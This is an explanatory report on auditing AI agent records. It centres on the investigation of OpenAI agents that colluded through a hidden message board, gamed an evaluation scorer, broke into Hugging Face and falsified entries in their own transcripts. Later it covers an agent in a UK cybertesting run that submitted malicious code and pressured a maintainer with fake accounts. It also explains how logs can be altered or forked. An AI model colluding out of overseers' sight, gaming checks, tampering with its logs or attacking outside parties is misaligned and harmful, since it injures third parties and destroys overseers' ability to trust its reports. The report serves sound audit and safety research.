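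With such an estimate, an auditor could tell the bank that its assistant gives unsuitable mortgage advice in about one conversation in a thousand, but the bank would still not have a complete list of the customers who received that advice.

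## What happened when outside investigators checked one set of AI records against another?

An auditor who has only a deployment log can't tell how much is missing from it. After some of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, outside investigators could estimate how much was missing from the agents' transcripts because they had a second record to compare them with.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to OpenAI's test machines. Many agents had impossible tasks. They soon learned to work out the hidden strings without breaking in, but expected an automated scorer to check how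 they had got them. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the scorer worked. They broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

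### Two records of the same agents

On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that the agents had used as their main message board. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for a message. Most of these were fragments, because the agents posted a file by cutting it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR reassembled the fragments and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Including entries it could not classify, METR put the total at over 70,000. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

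The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had found 1,196 of them by searching the ExploitGym runs of July 7 to 13 for the board's location followed by "zz". The rest came from a smaller, overlapping set that OpenAI had chosen earlier. Many of the transcripts were millions of words long.

Both records came from OpenAI, so neither was outside evidence in the way a bank's reply to an auditor is, but different software produced them. Artifactory stored the message, while OpenAI's test software recorded the agent posting it. If OpenAI left a transcript out, that agent's messages would still be on the board. The records were worth comparing because they could disagree.

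The investigators were lucky to have the board. OpenAI never intended it to exist, and an agent that breaks the rules while acting alone usually leaves no second record of this kind.

### Tracing 100 messages

METR drew 100 messages at random from those sent between July 7 and July 13, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, but not the action itself. It could not find an author for the last one.

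METR could explain most of the six messages. Some were sent after their author's transcript ended, which suggests that the transcript had been cut short. One agent sent two of them during a period that was later erased by a reset. A reset returns an agent's computer and memory to an earlier state and deletes the most recent part of its transcript, but leaves its messages on the board. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. METR's detailed breakdown lists seven such messages instead of six, apparently because it includes one sent by a background script under two headings.

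METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the dataset held a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity there. The second figure is lower because transcripts in the dataset can have gaps. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on a sample of 100 messages. If 99 of the 100 have a known author, the true share could be as low as about 95 percent. If 93 have a known action, the true share is probably between 86 and 97 percent. Using a different method, METR also estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with these figures.

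Tracing the agents' messages to the transcripts is the same test as tracing forty dispatch notes to the wholesaler's ledger. Unlike the notes, the messages had no preprinted numbers, so a deleted message would have left no gap in the numbering. METR searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages and found several, but none that succeeded.

An untraced message is also harder to interpret than an unrecorded sale. If an auditor finds that the wholesaler left out a sale of 20, the auditor knows receivables are 20 too low. But if 7 percent of the agents' actions are missing, they could be trivial messages or the most important step in the attack.

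Tracing from the board to the transcripts can't show whether the board was complete. The agents had started at least one other board five hours earlier, and they also exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the copied part of Artifactory held at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorized messages within that program. METR thought this plausible but did not examine it carefully. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both records unless OpenAI's earlier selection happened to include it.

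### The first 285 transcripts

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the flaws the agents had exploited. Like the search OpenAI proposed for the ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case, this search could miss anything nobody had thought to look for.

METR also checked 100 random messages against this set. Fifteen of them concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the test, first on the same 15 messages and later on a larger sample.

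| Transcripts | Who ran the test | Messages | Author found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | METR | 15 about the attack | 3 |
| About 285 | OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 |
| About 285 | OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25 percent |
| About 1,300 | METR | 100 on any subject | 99 |

Three out of 15 is weak evidence by itself, since the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed the range to between 20 and 30 percent, and after allowing for matches its search had missed, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent. Without the board, the investigators could easily have mistaken 285 very long transcripts for a thorough record of the attack.

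Before this test, METR had proposed a list of broader datasets but offered to continue without them if it could state the limitations. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take a lot of time. After the test, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them the larger set.

The new transcripts changed the investigators' account considerably. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With transcripts from nearly all the message authors, they could see who had written and read a message and what each agent did next. They learned that "PHASEONE", a term in many messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had assumed it was a stage in a project.

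The investigators also discovered during this visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls that they found this on the second-to-last day. The larger dataset does not fully explain the discovery. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries, and METR added a new search specifically for tampering.

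### Dates, false entries and an unavailable model

The missing authors and missing stretches are failures of completeness. The transcripts also had problems with cutoff, which in a financial audit is about whether a sale is recorded in the right year. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not tell directly from the transcripts which agent had done something first.

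METR's investigators estimated the times of an agent's steps from moments when the agent had seen a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, they would date step 220 to 10:10. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

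This test was easier than dating an action in a long stretch with no known times, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough for an hour-by-hour account of most of the attack, but not for settling which of two agents had an idea first if they had it a few minutes apart.

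The false entries affect what auditors call occurrence, the assertion that a recorded event took place. METR found them in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7 percent. All were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." The two statements may concern different logs, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and could not resolve the apparent conflict, which would count as an unexplained difference in a bank reconciliation.

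Neither record could show what the agents would have done in other circumstances. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators could not prompt it. They could read that an agent with an impossible task had joined the attack, but they could not test whether the same model would still join if given a solvable task.

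### Who read the transcripts?

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that this used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid model usage), which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, for records that mostly cover a single week.

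The investigators found enough mistakes to expect that they had missed others. One AI reviewer left out a large amount of data when making an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten passages, but only three to six were real examples.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also connected to the case, since about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behavior sound too serious.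 METR saw no sign that the reviewers had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

An AI agent also carried out the tracing test, although errors there are easier to handle. If the agent attributes a message to an action, a person can look up the action and compare the two. A failure to find the author is much harder to check, as OpenAI showed when it found six authors where METR's reviewer had found three. Missed authors would make the dataset look less complete than it was.

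Reviewers' mistakes matter most for the claim that something never happened. METR found examples of agents considering whether to alert a human, but none of those agents did. If the dataset contained 90 percent of such alerts and a reviewer noticed 80 percent of those, the chance of finding a single alert would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If three agents had independently alerted a human, the chance of missing all three would be about 2 percent. The investigators can therefore be fairly sure that alerting humans was rare, but not that it never happened.

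METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors. But it considers an investigation of this size "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. METR could have had more time, or perhaps a different model to check Sol's work, but neither would have made the records more complete.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents and their behavior. The questions did not cover how the behavior had developed in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

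OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed parts of the method METR used to estimate what resets had erased, so readers can't check that figure. METR was allowed to describe these terms, and it stated at the top of the report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

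Critics objected to calling such an investigation independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could veto much of the text, and METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Some wanted investigators to have the same access as official accident investigators, by law if necessary. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, says the public still knows very little about the break-in to OpenAI's systems that finally alerted the company. It also notes that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents.

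According to OpenAI, on-call staff discovered on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the board's significance when they allowed testing to resume on July 7. Both dates fall within the period METR studied, but METR's questions didn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI itself hired the outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, who validated key findings.

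METR wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its judgments in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. It took no payment apart from the credits. It praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand transcripts with their reasoning intact and for making nine researchers available, and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

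The critics are right about the terms. A financial auditor would not be independent in any normal sense if the client chose which months to examine and could delete sentences from the opinion. But the exercise went better than those terms suggest. METR's test showed that the transcripts were inadequate, and OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample and then provided over four times as many. This is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated in this case, but it is a weak basis for relying on other companies, because OpenAI could have refused and METR had no right to insist.

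### Matching records at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack comes from Hugging Face, which had no stake in protecting OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face published the disclosure on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized that its models might be involved.

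On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same storage account. These matches would be very hard to explain as coincidence. METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access on July 13, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

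Hugging Face's records could confirm what reached its servers, but not how the agents had organized themselves. The main evidence for how they organized is the board and the transcripts, which are good enough to support METR's broad account. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and the missing 10 percent or so of activity is unlikely to change either number much. The agents' written reasoning shows the reasons they gave for joining, but it can't show that those reasons caused them to join.

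OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines running Artifactory. With that access, the agents could have changed or deleted old messages, including some from the days METR studied. METR thinks this is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but it could not check because it had no transcripts of the break-in.

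## Can AI records be made complete and tamper-evident?

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, and other parts of the transcripts were missing. These faults need different remedies. Computer scientists have good methods for showing that nobody has altered an entry. Finding an event that was never logged is harder and usually requires a second record kept by someone else.

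### A chain of three entries

Suppose a customer asks the wholesaler's assistant for a $300 refund, a staff member refuses, and the assistant pays anyway. The log has three entries, and for each one the logging software computes a hash, or fingerprint, from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
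|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer 804 requests a $300 refund | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2. Staff member refuses | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3. Assistant pays $300 | b940 | 2fd3 |

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed word in place of the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2, its fingerprint changes from b940 to, say, 51a8. Entry 3 still contains b940, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

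But someone who controls the file could also recompute entry 3. The altered chain would then be consistent but end in a different fingerprint, such as e06d. Or they could delete entry 3, leaving a shorter chain with nothing visibly wrong.

One defense is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. It works only if nobody at the company can turn the block off. Another is to give the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If the wholesaler emails 2fd3 to its auditor that evening, the auditor can later see that the altered chain doesn't produce it. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the log until it does that check.

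*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these defenses by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the last entry. Saving a combined fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries revealed those too. Neither method revealed a forked history, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Publishing the combined fingerprints on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls, revealed all ten forks.

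Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest entries before the next fingerprint was published. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be simpler when both sides already trust one. The wholesaler could probably use email instead.

These methods show that an entry has not changed since its fingerprint reached the outside party, but not that the entry was true. If the assistant had originally written "staff member approves", the chain would have preserved that false entry. If the software had never logged the payment, the chain would have ended at entry 2 and still passed every check.

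Most AI agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

### Recording decisions as well as outputs

Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain in their design for logging a model's whole life cycle. The design has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs attached to existing software create an entry when, for example, fine-tuning starts, an evaluation finishes or someone changes a prompt template.
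- **Store.** The entries go into an append-only, hash-chained log.
- **Use.** An auditor can recheck the chain, pull out every event for one model, and compare two releases.

People's decisions get their own entries. An approval might authorize a release, and a waiver allows a limited exception to a normal control. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the company has a license for its data. Each entry records who is responsible, their reasons, what the decision covers and any conditions. The bank with the mortgage assistant could then look up who had authorized an emergency fix instead of searching through old emails.

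In another hypothetical case, a hospital finds that patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up after doctors began using an AI assistant to draft visit notes. The log would show which version of the assistant each unit used, when its prompts changed and whether doctors had to review the drafts. Staff would still have to read the patients' charts to find out whether the assistant contributed to the delays.

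Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version that developers can add to common training software with few changes. They acknowledge that a busy system could produce millions of entries, that combining logs from several components is difficult, and that companies could misuse logs to watch workers or users. They describe a verified timeline as "complete relative to the stored log". This is much weaker than completeness in an audit because it doesn't cover events that never reached the log.

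*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging tool that lets a reviewer work backwards from a conclusion. Each entry links to the earlier entries it depended on, so a reviewer could trace the unsuitable mortgage recommendation to the catalog page the model had retrieved. The log can store a fingerprint of the page instead of its text, in which case the bank would also need to keep the page to show what the model had read.

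Nakrani found that recording each event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for a simple list with no protection. That is 93 times as long, but negligible compared with a single model step, which usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Rechecking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

AuditWeave also detected all 2,000 alterations in a test, 500 each of edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order. As Nakrani points out, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the test mainly shows that the code is correct. The test did not include an attacker who recomputes the whole chain, which AuditWeave can't detect by itself. Lodging fingerprints with an outside party is left for future work. A plain chain also doesn't reveal the loss of its last entry, so AuditWeave may have detected every deletion only because the trials never removed that entry.

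### Flight recorders and logbooks

A 2026 consensus report organized by Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing AI agents. Under that principle, authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during and after a run. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. It also recommends that organizations deploying agents protect the logs from tampering and use them to trigger alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep their logs consistent.

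Experts disagree about whether to record an AI's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately designed their recorder to omit it because it varies between models, it may contain private information or trade secrets, and model developers sometimes forbid customers to log it. These concerns are fair, but without the written reasoning METR would have known much less about the reasons the agents gave for attacking Hugging Face.

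The Singapore guidance on auditability also doesn't call for a second record kept by another party. People often compare AI logs to aircraft flight recorders. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes a flight recorder's credibility to being sealed by its manufacturer and opened by an independent investigator. Nobody has to take the crew's word for what it contains. An agent's log, even a tamper-evident one, is more like a logbook that the crew writes.

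The proposed remedy is a security chip that certifies which software is writing the log. An auditor could then detect if a company had replaced its logging software with a version that omits large refunds. But the chip wouldn't reveal an action that bypassed the logging software. Bindschaedler and colleagues call their system a flight recorder but explicitly exclude completeness from its goals.

Another approach is to block any action that has no record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that doesn't answer until it has safely stored its decision. If the log fails, the agent has to stop. Stopping would be sensible for an agent that handles refunds, but it could be dangerous for one that passes on hospital alarms. The log may also list permitted actions that never took place, and it can't include actions that bypass the checkpoint.

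### Who else could keep a record?

An agent's own summary of its work does not work well as a second record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only 9.4 percent of the actions on average. Any summary has to leave things out, but here the agent also chooses what to include.

Records kept by other people or systems are more promising, though each covers only part of what an agent does.

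| Second record | Who keeps it | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Company renting out the model | Text missing from the log | What the text meant |
| Computing-use record | Cloud company | Heavy use at a time when the log is empty | Small omissions |
| Tool or website log | Payment firm, email service or website | Missing or altered actions | Conversations that led to no action |
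| Customer's copy | Customer | An altered or missing conversation | Conversations nobody saved |

Tool logs are the most useful records for checking particular actions. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. They narrow this to a claim an auditor can check, that in March a person approved the recipient and attachment of every email to outsiders that had an attachment before it was sent. The auditor compares the agent's log, a server's log of approvals, and the mail system's log of deliveries.

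For one email, the agent's log, the mail system's records and the server's log all agree. For a second, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window and the mail system delivered the email, but the server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim that every delivered email was approved, whatever else is missing. For a third, the server lost its records for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval.

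All three logs belong to the firm, although different systems write them, so a record from outside would be stronger. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services that agents use issue signed receipts for what they receive. An auditor could verify each receipt but couldn't tell whether someone had withheld others. Sending every receipt to several independent logs would help, because hiding a receipt would require all of them to omit it.

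Ojewale and colleagues' software can store a fingerprint of each answer without storing its full text. If a customer saved the exact text, an auditor could check it against the fingerprint even after the company had deleted its own copy. A screenshot might not preserve every character, though. People who save conversations are also probably more likely to have had a problem, so their copies are useful for investigating complaints but would give a misleading estimate of how often the assistant fails.

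Outsiders may not get any of these records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that investigators without full access often depend on a provider's voluntary cooperation, as METR did.

### The missing 0.6 billion tokens

Suppose an online retailer rents a model and pays for each token (word or word fragment) the model generates. The developer's billing meter shows 10.0 billion tokens for November, but the retailer's transcripts contain 9.4 billion. An auditor would ask the retailer to explain the difference, as with the wholesaler's bank statement.

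| | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Developer's meter | 10.00 |
| Written reasoning that the developer billed for but didn't pass on | −0.35 |
| Staff tests, stored in a separate log | −0.12 |
| Answers lost when connections failed | −0.08 |
| Answers billed in November but logged in December | −0.03 |
| Unexplained | −0.02 |
| Retailer's transcripts | 9.40 |

The auditor would have to check each explanation. The test log should contain 0.12 billion tokens, for example, and the December transcripts should include the late answers. The largest item is harder to check because only the developer has the written reasoning.

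The meter is good evidence partly because the two companies have opposite interests. The developer loses money if the meter counts too few tokens, and the retailer has a reason to complain if it counts too many. A developer's meter of its own internal use would lack this protection. Records of computing time could serve as a substitute, but only a rough one, because the number of tokens a chip generates per hour varies with the task. If those records implied a total between 9 and 11 billion tokens, they would be consistent with both the meter and the transcripts.

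The unexplained 0.02 billion tokens are 0.2 percent of the total, a gap that a financial auditor might well ignore. But they could amount to 40,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and a message that approves an improper refund may be only 20 tokens long.

Even if the totals matched exactly, the auditor would know only that the transcripts contained the right volume of text. Someone could have replaced a damaging conversation with a harmless one of the same length. If the developer also kept a fingerprint of each answer, the auditor could check each answer in the transcripts against its fingerprint and catch the replacement. That would establish what the model wrote, but somebody would still have to read it to judge whether it was acceptable.

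### Estimating what every log missed

An auditor with two incomplete logs can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. Suppose one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both. The first log contains 720 of the second log's 800 actions, or 90 percent. If it also contains 90 percent of all actions, there were 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 actions in total. The two logs together list 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

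Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system, then estimated how many actions the agents had taken. The estimate combined two logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. Its 95 percent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs had technical problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to just under the 90 percent target set in advance. Without the record of final changes, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

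The method assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely to be missing from another. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20 percent more of the actions that left no trace in the final record. The range then contained the true number less than a fifth of the time, but it was barely wider than before, and an auditor would have seen no sign of the problem in the result. The method is therefore reasonable for ordinary equipment failures but unsafe if a company or an agent may be hiding the same actions from every log. Numbering every action from a single trusted counter is better where possible, provided no action can bypass the counter.

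### What better records would cost

Text takes little space to store. At roughly four bytes per token, the retailer's 10 billion tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a million events would add around half a gigabyte. Screenshots and retrieved documents would need much more space.

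Privacy is a bigger problem, especially if a second company has to keep its own copy of people's conversations. Fingerprints reduce the amount of personal data in the log but don't remove the risk. Anyone with the fingerprint of a short, predictable message could try likely messages until one matched.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest encrypting each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would get three keys, and could check the fingerprints of the other 997 without reading them. The company would erase a conversation by destroying that conversation's key, which would leave the chain intact. But the software derives these keys from a master key for the whole batch, so the company would have to destroy or replace the master key too. A court could also demand the master key and read the whole batch. Whether destroying keys satisfies European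 data protection law is unsettled.

To protect trade secrets, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed references that give a few harmless details, such as a model's version and a file's fingerprint. The bank could then confirm that its model's developer had recorded a particular training run, but judging whether the training data were suitable would still require someone to look at them.

A more basic limit is that even a perfect log supports only claims about what a system did and how people built and ran it. Missing entries can still distort judgments about the future. The wholesaler's forecast of fewer than 5 unapproved refunds per 10,000 conversations allows at most 19 in 40,000. If the log shows 12 but missed another 10, the forecast looks right even though it was wrong, and an auditor who relied on the log would place too much trust in the next forecast.

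## Does reconstructing a model's behavior count as audit evidence?

Even a complete log may not be enough to answer an auditor's question. It may show that an agent attacked a company but not why, or the question may be about a message that nobody has sent yet. Other logs have gaps. In these cases, investigators turn to reconstruction, which means working out after the fact what a model did or why. They may run the model again on the same input, let a model continue from a recorded situation, question the model or read its reasoning, or change something in its training to see whether the behavior changes.

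Financial auditors also reconstruct past quantities. If an auditor counts 900 boxes in the wholesaler's warehouse on January 10, and the records show that 60 boxes have left and 40 have arrived since December 31, there must have been 920 at year-end. Nobody can work back this way from a model's January answers to its December answers, so the model's auditor has to judge the relevance and reliability of each method separately.

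### Running the model again

Imagine a customer who complains that on November 12 the wholesaler's assistant promised her a refund on opened goods. The log has her message, but the answer is missing. Running the message again should recover the answer, provided the wholesaler and the model's developer have kept everything that affected it:

- the weights, and the exact version of the software that ran them
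- the system prompt and the conversation up to that point
- any documents the model retrieved and any results its tools returned
- the sampling settings and the random seed, a number from which the software generates its "random" choices
- the type of chip and the precision of its arithmetic
- the number of other requests the server was handling at the time

The last item matters because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 when added from the left and 1,010 when added from the right. In a language model, a much smaller difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model outputs.

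Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times. They had switched off random sampling, so the software always picked the most probable token. They still got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared later in the text.

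The answers differed because a server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up the numbers for each one. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The researchers rewrote the model's basic operations to keep the order the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

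If the developer ran ordinary software on November 12, an auditor who gets a different answer today can't conclude that anyone tampered with the log. Newer checks allow for small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues give a verifier a trusted copy of the model and the original random seed. The verifier compares each token in the recorded answer with the one its own copy would choose after the same preceding text, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a cheaper, heavily compressed version of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) instead has the provider store a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens.

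Both methods need a recorded answer to check, so neither would recover the answer missing from November 12. The seed also has to be outside the provider's control. Otherwise, the provider could try many seeds and keep an answer it liked.

It is less clear whether such a re-run is reperformance. When an auditor repeats the staff's bank reconciliation, the two underlying records determine the right result, and any departure from it is a mistake. A model's output has no right result in this sense. If the assistant wrongly promised the refund, an exact re-run would repeat the promise, confirming what the assistant wrote but not that the answer was acceptable. An exact re-run is therefore closer to recalculation. Repeating the staff's 1,000 test requests and scoring them by the same rules would be a better example of reperformance, although the auditor should expect a similar pass rate, not an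 identical one.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

An auditor may be able to learn how a new version of the assistant will behave by putting it into old situations, without reproducing the old answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks many such replies for known kinds of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

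Secondary reports of this work cite OpenAI's figures of 92 percent accuracy on whether a misbehavior would become more or less common, and a median error of a factor of 1.5. The accuracy figure covers only 13 cases, and Williams and colleagues got the direction right in 12 of them. In all 13, the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the misbehavior involved disallowed content, such as sexual material, rather than actions such as deceiving users about tools. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64 to nearly 100 percent. Across all the categories the researchers tracked, accuracy was 84 percent.

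The median error in OpenAI's own summary means that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later observed, but some were much further off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

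A forecast should also beat a simple guess. The researchers compared theirs with the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but no more accurate overall. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody can identify them before release.

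The largest errors came mostly from the replay itself, because its software and tools did not behave quite like the live ones. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own past conversations, its rate of misbehavior in some categories differed greatly from its rate in real use. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They regard this as an engineering problem, and a later OpenAI test gives that view some support. OpenAI simulated coding agents' tools with an AI model that could consult the original files and tool results, and another model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did little better than chance.

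Replayed conversations have an advantage over invented tests because they come from ordinary use and look like it. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and almost all of the material from traditional evaluations.

The wholesaler could replay its November conversations before switching to a new model. If the replays contained 4 unapproved refunds per 10,000 conversations, and its forecasts were as accurate as OpenAI's, there would be about an even chance that the true rate was between 2.7 and 6. That estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the company could keep its promise of fewer than 5. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also assumes that customers will keep writing the kinds of messages they wrote in November. Outside auditors rarely have recent conversations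 to replay, and when OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from a public collection instead, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Resuming an attack

Investigators can also use a recorded situation to study a failure that has already happened. In July 2026, the UK's AISI was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

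In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI could establish from its records what the agent had done, but not when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

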